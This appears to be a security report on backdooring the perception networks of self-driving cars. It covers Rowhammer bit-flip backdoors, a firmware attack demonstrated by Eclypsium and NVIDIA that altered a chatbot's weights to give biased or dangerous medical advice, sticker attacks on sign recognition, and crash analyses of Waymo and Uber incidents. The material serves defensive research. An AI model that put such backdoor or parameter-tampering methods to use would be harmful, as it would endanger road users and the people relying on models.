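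However, the changed bits account for less than half of the attack's success rate. As a defence, Roy and colleagues kept ResNet-20's parameters out of all the memory known to be vulnerable on the Micron module. The success rate fell from 95 to 62 per cent in the eight-bit version and from 90 to 49 per cent in the 32-bit version. The patch achieves these lower rates on an unaltered network because it works partly as an adversarial example. The patch is also large, and would be about 23 cm wide on a 75 cm stop sign that filled the picture.

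ROBBIN assumes that the attacker can run an ordinary program on the same computer as the network, knows the network's parameters and has had time to map the weak cells in that computer's memory. Roy and colleagues consider shared cloud and edge computers, where the same model stays loaded for a long time. The backdoor exists only in working memory, so it disappears when the computer reloads the model from storage. A restart after a crash therefore removes the evidence, as it does with a simple frame counter, and an attacker would have to repeat the attack whenever a car restarted its driving computer.

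Keeping parameters out of vulnerable memory can rule out much of a module. On the SK Hynix module, 7.1 per cent of memory pages (blocks of four kilobytes) had at least one weak cell, compared with 36.7 per cent on the Micron and 60.9 per cent on the Samsung. Roy and colleagues suggest blocking only the weakest pages, since their attacks never used more than 130, but they have not tested whether an attacker could adapt to this.

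### BridgeHammer

A separate graphics card copies the network's parameters into its own memory, where a program on the main processor cannot easily disturb them. A graphics unit built into the same chip as the processor often has no memory of its own, so it reads the parameters from memory the two share. *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) used this shared memory to attack a network on the graphics unit from a program on the processor.

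They used the same model of Intel processor as the ROBBIN study, with its built-in graphics unit and 8 gigabytes of shared DDR4 memory. They designed the backdoors with ROBBIN's method, so the design again included the unwanted bit changes. All the networks classified CIFAR-10 pictures. Accuracy and success rates are in per cent.

| Network | Number format | Changed bits | Accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate |
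|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 8-bit integer | 70 | 90.5 | 82.8 | 89.7 |
| VGG-16 | 8-bit integer | 319 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 90.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 8-bit integer | 1,513 | 90.9 | 87.3 | 84.4 |
| ResNet-20 | 32-bit floating point | 359 | 91.3 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| VGG-16 | 32-bit floating point | 496 | 93.3 | 85.9 | 90.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 32-bit floating point | 1,701 | 96.1 | 85.1 | 88.7 |

The average success rate was 88.9 per cent, and the average clean accuracy was 86.3 per cent, about six points lower than before the attack. The eight-bit networks lost about four points on average and the 32-bit networks about eight, which fits the eight-bit format's limit on the size of each change. The Vitis Trojan caused almost no loss of accuracy. However, a tester is unlikely to notice the loss in BridgeHammer, because the network is intact during testing and changes only after it is loaded.

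The attack requires more access than ROBBIN does. The attacker must track the program that loads the network and pause it twice, once to arrange the parameters in memory and once to change them. Linux normally lets ordinary users pause only their own programs, so the attacker would need access to the victim's account or special rights. In a car, a monitoring circuit might also detect that the vision software had stopped responding.

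Wang and colleagues tested a simple defence: their program hashed the parameters in shared memory just before the network processed its first picture, and did not run the network if the hash was wrong. The check took 2.4 milliseconds for the eight-bit ResNet-20 and 206 milliseconds for the eight-bit ResNet-50. It works here because the false values, unlike those of the Vitis Trojan, are in main memory. But it runs only once, so it would miss a bit that changed afterwards. A car processing 30 frames a second has 33 milliseconds per frame, which is too short for a 206-millisecond check, but it could repeat the check every few seconds in the background.

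### Whether the same attacks would work in a car

Car computers have much in common with the machine in BridgeHammer. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *What it is all about*, they combine ordinary processors, graphics units, accelerators and DRAM, and driver assistance can use LPDDR, a low-power memory developed for phones and tablets. NVIDIA's Jetson computers are made mainly for robots but are related to the company's car computers. Wang and colleagues describe them as having a processor and a graphics unit that share LPDDR, but leave tests on them to future work. GPUHammer, ROBBIN and BridgeHammer all used desktop or workstation hardware, and nobody appears to have published a Rowhammer backdoor on a car chip.

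The memory itself is unlikely to rule out such an attack. *GPUBreach* (2026), a paper on another attack on graphics cards, cites earlier work that changed bits in several generations of LPDDR, including some with error correction. *GPUHammer*, by Lin and colleagues, cites laboratory measurements in which the first bits changed after about 139,000 accesses in DDR3, 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4. According to OSG (2026), a computing network for researchers, NVIDIA's security notice on Rowhammer covers its SoC products as well as its graphics cards. An SoC, such as Orin or Thor, is a single chip that combines a processor with other units. The notice gives general guidance and is not evidence that either chip is vulnerable.

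Error-correcting memory could greatly hinder these attacks, but the processor used for ROBBIN and BridgeHammer does not support it. In the smallest eight-bit backdoors, the attack changed only about four to six bits in each four-kilobyte page, so most of these bits were probably far enough apart for error correction to repair them. Error correction also repairs random faults, which gives carmakers another reason to use it.

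Access is probably a bigger obstacle. Cloud companies rent the same machine to strangers, but a carmaker has no reason to let strangers run programs on its driving computer. An attacker would first have to break in, or find a car in which downloaded apps share memory with the driving software. They would also have to map the weak memory cells in each car separately. A Rowhammer backdoor prepared for one car, unlike a Trojan in a chip's design, would therefore probably fail in another car of the same model.

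### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

An attacker who controls the computer's low-level software can change a model's parameters while the model is in use, without needing weak memory cells. On 29 October 2026 the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration of such an attack, carried out with NVIDIA and described in Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026). In one example, the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home, according to 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, a Taiwanese news report. Eclypsium says that such an attack can take less than a minute, that users notice nothing and that the problem is not limited to NVIDIA's hardware.

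The weakness is again the time between checking a model and using it. Eclypsium calls this an "integrity gap" in a report quoted at length in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). After the computer verifies and loads the file, any component with enough privileges can alter the copy in memory. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) lists several such components, including firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls a device), memory controllers and the small management processors that let staff maintain a server remotely. The easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers.

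This kind of control gives an attacker several advantages over Rowhammer. The attacker can write exact values without causing unwanted changes, and error correction will accept those values. Malicious firmware could also survive a restart and alter the parameters again each time the model loads.

According to 何, NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory access controls block this route. That answer is fair if the controls work and the attacker has not already taken over the component that enforces them. Two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings.

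The demonstration concerned chatbots and the computers that run them, not vehicles. The published examples show a model biased on a chosen subject, not a camera network that responds to a sticker. A car computer can have the same security gap, because it also has firmware and a memory controller and may check the model only when loading it. But a car has different firmware and access controls, and usually no customers running their own programs, so the demonstration does not show how hard a car would be to attack.

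## From a misread sign to a collision

How often a wrong label ends in a crash depends on the rest of the car and on the traffic. A car can misread a stop sign in some frames and still stop, or drive past the sign without hitting anything. The best evidence comes from studies of adversarial examples printed on stickers. Their results also apply to backdoors, because the tracking software and the planner respond to a wrong label in the same way whatever caused it.

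The car has to recognise the sign early enough to stop. Braking from speed *v* at a constant rate *a* takes a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, comfortable braking at 3 m/s² takes about 32 m. Hard braking at 8 m/s² takes 12 m, so a car that first reads the sign correctly less than 12 m from the line cannot stop in time.

### Tests on four commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested the sign recognition in four production cars. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that the four were among these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson.

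Wang and colleagues used stickers designed to stop a camera from detecting a sign. Three earlier research teams had published methods for making such stickers but not their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the methods. The networks in the cars are secret, so they made two versions with each method, one to fool YOLO v5 and one to fool Faster R-CNN, which are both public detection networks. They drove each car past the signs at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the roof of a car park, three times for each version. An attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it, which is before passing a stop sign or just after passing a speed limit sign.

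| Car | Sign | Sticker versions that hid the sign | Car remembered the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| 2 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Two of the 30 combinations worked every time and the other 28 never worked, an overall success rate of 6.67 per cent. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent against networks the attacker had not seen. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is too generous, because it includes every car sold by all five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four of them.

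### Signs that stay in memory

The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment. Wang and colleagues parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reported the sign after 60 seconds, the longest time tested. Ordinary tracking software drops an object within about three seconds of last detecting it. These cars apparently store a sign's type and position and delete them only after passing that position.

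Wang and colleagues suggest that this memory is a major reason why the stickers failed. It cannot be the only reason, because all six versions also failed on Car 1, which had no such memory. The evidence for stop signs is also limited, since only two of the cars could read them and only one of those two kept them in memory.

Memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to make a false one appear. To hide a sign, the attack has to work during the whole approach, because one successful detection puts the sign into memory. A false sign only has to fool the car once. Wang and colleagues express this in two measures:

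SysHA = ∏ *f*ᵢ^(*d*/(*nvt*))

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − *f*ᵢ)^(*d*/(*nvt*))

SysHA estimates how often a hiding attack succeeds against the whole system, and SysAA does the same for an appearing attack. The sign becomes detectable at distance *d*, which the researchers divide into *n* equal sections. The attack's per-frame success rate in section *i* is *f*ᵢ. The car drives at speed *v* and needs time *t* to memorise a sign, so it has *d*/(*vt*) chances to memorise it.

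Suppose the sign is visible for five seconds, the car needs one second to memorise it, and the attack works half the time throughout. With the same success rate per frame, the chance of hiding the sign is 0.5⁵, or 3 per cent, while the chance of making a false sign appear is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97 per cent.

Wang and colleagues recalculated the results of the published hiding attacks in this way, assuming an attacker who knows the network. The figure for one attack fell from 56.8 to 6.6 per cent, for another from 47.5 to 5.2 per cent, and for the strongest from 87.1 to 45.1 per cent. The appearing attack from the same paper as the strongest hiding attack scored 87.6 per cent.

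Based on the formulas, the rooftop tests also seem to have a weakness. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 m, compared with 3.6 seconds at 50 km/h, so it has six times as many chances to memorise the sign. Some stickers that failed on the roof might have worked at normal speed.

A later study supports the prediction that false signs are easier. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) printed patterns that most people did not take for traffic signs. Two commercial cars displayed the false sign, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning about children crossing, in 97 per cent of runs. In simulation, a false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while three earlier designs never did. The simulated car recognised the earlier designs only at short range, too late to affect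 its driving.

### Ten frames of the same sign

A Trojan that turns a stop sign into a right-of-way sign both hides one sign and makes another appear. Wang and colleagues did not test attacks of this kind, but they note that the result would depend on whether a later reading replaces a remembered one. If the car keeps its first reading, it acts on what it saw from farthest away. If new readings replace old ones, the speed limit it follows depends on the last reading before the sign, and the display might alternate between a stop sign and the false one.

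The number of correct readings the car needs also matters. The Trojan that Warnecke and colleagues put into the Vitis accelerator caused the wrong label in 78.15 per cent of single pictures. Suppose a car takes ten frames of the sign and each has this chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Then

P(all ten wrong) = 0.7815¹⁰ ≈ 0.085

P(at least six wrong) = Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.7815ᵏ × 0.2185¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.95,

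where the sum runs from *k* = 6 to 10 and C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* frames out of ten. A car that keeps any correct reading would miss the stop sign about 8.5 per cent of the time, while one that takes the majority would miss it about 95 per cent of the time.

However, remembering a sign does not help if the car must first read it correctly several times in a row. Baidu's open driving software, Apollo, starts tracking an object only after detecting it in four consecutive frames, according to Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* If a car applied that rule to the label "stop", it would almost never confirm the sign within ten frames, and would have only about a 10 per cent chance of confirming it within 60 frames, or two seconds.

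In practice the frames are not independent. Each shows the same sign and sticker in nearly the same light and from nearly the same angle as the last, so if the network misreads one frame, it will probably misread the next. In the extreme case, the Trojan would work on every frame for 78.15 per cent of signs and on no frames for the rest, so the rule for combining frames would make no difference.

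| Rule for accepting the stop sign | Missed if frames are independent | Missed if all ten frames agree |
|---|---|---|
| Any correct reading | 8.5% | 78% |
| Majority | 95% | 78% |
| Four correct readings in a row | 99% | 78% |

In the majority row, a car with five readings of each kind counts as recognising the sign. Real cars probably fall between the two columns, so memory offers less protection than the 8.5 per cent figure suggests.

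Simulations also show that consecutive errors matter. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a simulated car following another could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate, as long as it never went long without detecting the other car. *The missing link* (2021), which proposes a way to argue that a perception system is safe, also treats dangerous errors as sequences of frames. It warns that the link between single-frame errors and such sequences changes with the driving conditions. Converting a single success rate into a risk per junction therefore requires recordings of complete approaches.

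### A trigger that is readable only at close range

The sticker may also be too small for the camera to make out when the car has to decide whether to brake. With the camera from the ShrinkBox example, a 75 cm stop sign is about 17 pixels wide at 32 m and 54 at 10 m. The Vitis Trojan's trigger is about a quarter of the sign's width, so it would be about 4 pixels wide at 32 m and 14 at 10 m, compared with 50 in the laboratory pictures. A sharper camera would help the car read signs, but it would also make the trigger more likely to work.

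Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *FIGhost*, a study of a software-level backdoor triggered by fluorescent ink under ultraviolet light. On real signs 60 cm across, the attack worked in at least 94 per cent of pictures taken from 5 m but much less often beyond 20 m, where the sign appeared too small. Two other physical tests of backdoored detectors, *Detector Collapse* (2024) and *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023), also found that triggers became less reliable with distance and at wide angles.

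Yuan and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because a car decides what to do only once it is close enough to recognise the sign. That may be true in slow traffic, but at 50 km/h a car has to start braking 32 m before the line to stop comfortably. If it recognises the stop sign by then and the trigger becomes readable at 20 m, it has already slowed to about 40 km/h. The car will still stop if it keeps its first reading, but if a new reading replaces the old one, it may release the brakes and enter the junction at that speed.

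In their 2023 simulations, Wang and colleagues showed that the distance at which an attack hides a stop sign matters. They filmed real stop signs with stickers from 45 m down to 4 m and measured how often four networks detected them. They used these rates in a driving simulator with a tracker, a planner and controls for steering and braking. At 25, 30 and 35 mph, none of the earlier attacks made the car cross the stop line, although the best of them hid the sign in 71.2 per cent of frames on average. The stickers worked mainly at long range. As the car came closer, it detected the sign and started tracking it while there was still room to brake.

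Wang and colleagues then redesigned the stickers for the distances at which the car has to decide. The share of runs in which the car crossed the line rose from zero to around 70 per cent on average. The attack worked more often at higher speeds, because a faster car has to recognise the sign from farther away. With the YOLO v5 network, the redesigned stickers succeeded in 10 per cent of runs at 25 mph, 80 per cent at 30 mph and 100 per cent at 35 mph.

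The zero result for the earlier attacks depends on hard braking. When the simulated car braked at only 3.4 m/s² from 35 mph, one of the original stickers made it cross the line in 20 per cent of runs with Apollo's tracking settings and 50 per cent with those of Autoware, another open driving system. At 6 m/s², that sticker never made the car cross the line. The simulator dropped detections at random within each range of distances, as if the frames were independent. Long gaps in detection are probably more common on a real road, so the simulations may underestimate the danger.

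### Four steps from error to harm

Even a car that drives through a stop sign usually needs other traffic to cause a crash. The chance of a crash in one approach is the product of four probabilities:

P(crash) = P(*M*) × P(*A* | *M*) × P(*C* | *M*, *A*) × P(*F* | *M*, *A*, *C*)

*M* means that the car misreads the sign, *A* that the planner acts on the wrong reading, *C* that other traffic is in the way, and *F* that the car fails to avoid it. The vertical bar means "given that", so each step assumes that the earlier ones have happened.

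Suppose a car that relies on the majority of its readings misreads the sign 95 per cent of the time, and its planner acts on the error 90 per cent of the time. Another road user is in the way in 5 per cent of these cases, and the car fails to avoid a collision in one in five of those. The chance of a crash is then 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.2, or about 0.0086, which is one crash in 117 approaches. The last three figures in the product are invented. The risk for each car is small, but if 1,000 affected cars passed the junction in a day, eight or nine would crash. If the cars used a correct reading whenever they had one, and so misread the sign only 8.5 per cent of the time, there would be fewer than one crash a day.

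Researchers have used similar models for ordinary errors. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which estimates the time between vehicle failures, uses recorded highway traffic to estimate the chance of a potentially dangerous situation at different speeds. Weighted by how often cars drive at each speed, the average chance is about 20 per cent, so roughly one severe perception error in five could cause the vehicle to fail. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), if the software that decides how to drive copes badly with perception errors, this causes accidents at junctions only when that software and the perception system both fail in the same dangerous situation.

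Random errors rarely produce such coincidences. An attacker can make them common by putting the sticker that triggers the backdoor at a busy junction with a poor view. If a frame counter triggers the backdoor instead, the attacker can't choose where the misreading happens.

The final step depends mainly on how early the car detects the danger. Suppose it enters the junction at 50 km/h, needs 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². If it detects a crossing car 20 m ahead, it stops with almost 4 m to spare. If a parked van hides the crossing car until it is 10 m away, the collision happens at about 36 km/h. A Trojan that affects only stop signs doesn't impair vehicle detection, so the car can still brake for crossing traffic, but it may not have enough room to stop.

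There is less evidence about end-to-end systems, which may not label signs separately. *AD²* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely tested attacks on them in closed-loop simulations, where the car's movements change what it sees next and one error can lead to others. *ReasonBreak* (2026) tested driving models that explain their decisions in words and found that the error in a planned path did not reliably predict the danger. One of the models often left the road even without an attack, which made the attack's effect harder to judge.

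### Which objects are most dangerous to misread

Engineers often rank failures by multiplying their probability by their severity. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) applies this method to traffic signs. Mistaking a 20 km/h limit for 70 km/h is dangerous, while mistaking a school crossing sign for a cycle crossing sign matters less because drivers should take care at both. For a backdoor, severity is the better guide, because the attacker chooses which error occurs and can cause a normally rare error often.

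The following ranking, from most to least dangerous, is based on how many other things have to go wrong before someone gets hurt.

| Source class | What else has to happen | Second source of information | Whether that source may share the accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | The car fails to detect the person in another way | Lidar, radar | Yes, if the accelerator runs their networks |
| Vehicle ahead | The car fails to measure the gap in another way | Radar, lidar | Yes, if the accelerator runs their networks |
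| Traffic light | Cross traffic enters on green | Usually none for the colour; at some junctions, a radio signal | A radio signal need not |
| Stop sign | Cross traffic arrives at the same time | Map | The stored map does not, but finding the car's position may |
| Speed limit | A hazard appears that the car could have avoided at the correct speed | Map | The stored map does not, but finding the car's position may |

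Missing a pedestrian can lead to a collision more directly than missing a stop sign, because the pedestrian is already in the car's path. Wang and colleagues also simulated a printed T-shirt that hides its wearer from the camera. The original design caused a collision in about 47 per cent of runs, although the original stop-sign stickers had caused no violations in the main tests. A version redesigned for the critical distances raised the collision rate to about 82 per cent. They suggest checking the camera against lidar but note that this is not a complete defence.

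If a Trojan changes "pedestrian" to "cyclist", the planner still receives a box around an object and will normally avoid it. The dangerous changes make a pedestrian or vehicle disappear, or relabel it as something the planner treats as safe to drive over. The Vitis Trojan changed only the labels of signs, so it does not show that an attacker could make a pedestrian disappear with equally few changes.

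Misjudging the position of a vehicle ahead can be as dangerous as misclassifying it. ShrinkBox made such vehicles seem farther away, and *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) cites overestimating the distance to a truck as an especially dangerous error. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested a related attack on cars that share sensor data. In the simulation, false data made a stopped vehicle that was partly blocking the lane appear to be out of the car's path. In four of ten runs, the car braked late, with less than 1.5 seconds left before a collision instead of 2.6. In the worst case, 0.1 seconds remained and the car was still driving at 22 km/h.

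Misreading a red light as green is more dangerous than missing a stop sign at a similar junction, because drivers on the other road probably have a green light and don't expect anyone to cross. A map can store where the traffic light is but not its current colour. Lidar and radar can't reliably read the colour either.

A misread speed limit rarely causes a crash on its own, and the car can still brake for obstacles. But it needs about 63 m to stop comfortably from 70 km/h, compared with 5 m from 20 km/h. Misreading a limit as too low can also be dangerous. Ma and colleagues warn that a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could make a car brake suddenly and be hit from behind.

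### When the second source fails too

A map is the most useful check on a stop sign because its record of the sign does not pass through the accelerator, but many cars may not use one this way. Wang and colleagues looked at the manuals and websites of 13 popular brands with sign recognition, and for 12 of them found no evidence that the system used anything besides the camera. A map can also be out of date, and it will not show a temporary stop sign at roadworks.

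Lidar and radar are most useful for detecting pedestrians and vehicles, but only if they do not fail at the same time as the camera. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from Mobileye, proposes a limit of one accident caused by a sensing mistake per billion hours. Nobody can test a complete system for that long, so it relies on separate sensing systems whose errors are nearly independent. If two systems each make a dangerous error once in about 32,000 hours, and the errors are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

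Even a weak link between the errors spoils this calculation. If each system fails with probability *p* and the correlation between their failures is *ρ*, the chance that both fail is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

A correlation of only 0.01 makes joint failures more than 300 times as frequent, at about one in three million hours. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated* (2021) warns that correlations this low are rare and that engineers have to demonstrate them by testing. Sensors can share a weakness even without an attack. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of radar and lidar software, which can both struggle to distinguish a stationary object from the background.

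An accelerator that runs the networks for several sensors is another shared point of failure. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that redundancy may not help when faults arise before the car combines the data from its sensors. A Trojan in a shared accelerator acts before that step, so it could falsify both the camera's and the lidar's results for the same object, and the two would agree when the software combines them.

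The Vitis Trojan replaced parameters of one camera network, so a lidar network on the same chip would have continued to work normally. To falsify the output of both, an attacker would need changes for each network and either a trigger that both could recognise or one that does not depend on the image, such as a frame counter. A radar unit that detects objects with its own processor would still measure the distance to a vehicle ahead independently, although it could not read a stop sign.

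## Recorded driving failures that resemble a triggered fault

Nobody has linked a backdoor to the failures of Waymo's robotaxis in 2025 and 2026, or to the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The causes found so far are ordinary software faults, design decisions and human mistakes. But each failure occurred mainly in one kind of scene, as a failure triggered through a backdoor would, so these cases show how scene-dependent failures play out on real roads.

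### Waymo and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and a stop sign extended from its side on an arm. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A driverless car from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, came out of a side street and stopped beside such a bus. It then drove around the front of the bus and past the stop arm while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that others had done the same.

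By 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had used cameras on its school buses to document 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing them. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5.20 to 9.30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon (Community Impact, 2025). Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defect investigations emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo agreed to a recall but not to suspending its service, because it believed its software fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

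Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. The mistake was therefore in prediction and planning, not in identifying the bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to this fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

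Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. School Bus Fleet reports that five of the 19 violations in Austin came after Waymo told the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. These five are weak evidence that the update failed, because many cars did not yet have it. A violation on 1 December is stronger evidence because every car had the update by then. The district told Fox Business that the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the car passed it (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*). By late January 2026 the district had documented 23 violations, according to Education Week (2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that schools in Atlanta recorded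 six more.

At least one of the later violations had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. Its software sent a remote employee in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. In this case the car did act on a wrong label, but the label came from a person. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers make this mistake too.

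In November 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation, still under way, into whether the repair had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total is confidential. The update may still have helped. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the repair, and the new investigation began almost a year after it, so most incidents could fall after the repair even if they had become rarer. In Austin, the count rose by only four in the two months after 20 November, although schools were closed for part of that time. Waymo says it has received no citations for passing school buses since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026).

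The stopped school bus plays a role similar to a backdoor's source class. After Waymo's cars had driven millions of miles, different cars in different cities made the same mistake when they encountered one. The cars shared a software release, just as cars with a Trojan in their accelerators would share a chip design.

A school bus with flashing lights is easy to recognise as the common factor in a series of failures, and cameras on the Austin buses recorded the evidence. But if a small sticker on a stop sign triggered a backdoor, there might be no camera nearby, and witnesses might not think to mention the sticker.

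### The fatal crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee in the driver's seat to supervise it. Its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 m away. At 71 km/h, the car could have stopped comfortably in about 65 m.

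The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Investigators at the NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Changes several times between vehicle and unknown object | Standing still or driving along the next lane |
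| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, Uber's software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. Calculating a speed requires at least two positions. If a person is 6 m from the car's lane and half a second later is 5.3 m from it, the person is approaching at 1.4 m/s, a normal walking pace. With the earlier position discarded, the software had no speed for the object and treated it as stationary. When a label lasted long enough to provide a speed, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, and neither prediction put the woman in front of the car.

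The pedestrian was about 50 m away 2.6 seconds before the impact, and the car could still have stopped in about 42 m within Uber's limits for automatic braking. The software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact, when 22 m remained. Stopping in that distance would have required a deceleration of about 8.4 m/s², more than the 7 m/s² Uber allowed.

Uber had also programmed the car to suppress braking for one second in an emergency. This gave the software time to check for a false alarm and the employee time to take over, but the car did not alert the employee when the second began. When it ended, the software still could not avoid the collision within its limits. It sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually, because it was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the severity of an unavoidable collision. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

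Braking at 7 m/s² from the moment the software recognised the danger would have reduced the impact speed to about 28 km/h. But Uber also capped the increase in braking at 5 m/s² per second. With that cap, the car would still have hit her at about 56 km/h, even without the one-second delay.

The employee was streaming a television programme on a phone and had looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. The last glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted about five. In a test under the same lighting, a police officer driving the car could see a person with a bicycle from 194 m away. The NTSB named the employee's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent such inattention. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

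The perception system's fault was that it misclassified the object and kept changing the classification. It detected the object early and continued to detect it, which should have been enough to avoid a collision. The misclassification became dangerous because the system was designed to discard the object's earlier positions, did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and held back the brakes. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the Volvo's radar could interfere with Uber's. In Volvo's simulations, its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three, although Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly.

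After the crash, Uber updated its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and stop suppressing braking. In Uber's simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the crash. It also classified the woman correctly, so the simulation does not show how much each change contributed.

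The Tempe crash shows that the danger of a Trojan that only relabels a pedestrian as a cyclist depends on how the car uses the label. In Uber's car, a Trojan that kept changing the label would have hidden the pedestrian's movement from the planner, even though the car would still have detected the pedestrian.

### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo has had a similar recurring problem with construction zones. In April and May 2026, 13 of its cars entered closed sections of freeways in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explained that the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Every driverless car had the updated software by 29 June.

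The problem came back in the autumn, when eight Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software again on 6 November, but within days three more cars drove into lanes that construction crews had marked off with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. It recalled all 4,488 of its cars but had no permanent repair by the end of November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or injury.

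Rivers also cites Waymo's figure that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure is compatible with the repeated failures at construction sites, because such sites make up only a small part of the driving.

### How an average hides a rare fault

Let *s* be the share of all junctions at which a backdoor's trigger is present, *a* the car's failure rate at ordinary junctions and *b* its failure rate at junctions with the trigger. The overall failure rate is

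*R* = (1 − *s*)*a* + *sb*.

Since *b* cannot be more than 1, the trigger can raise *R* by at most *s*. If one junction in a million has the trigger, a car that fails at every such junction adds no more than one failure per million junctions to its record.

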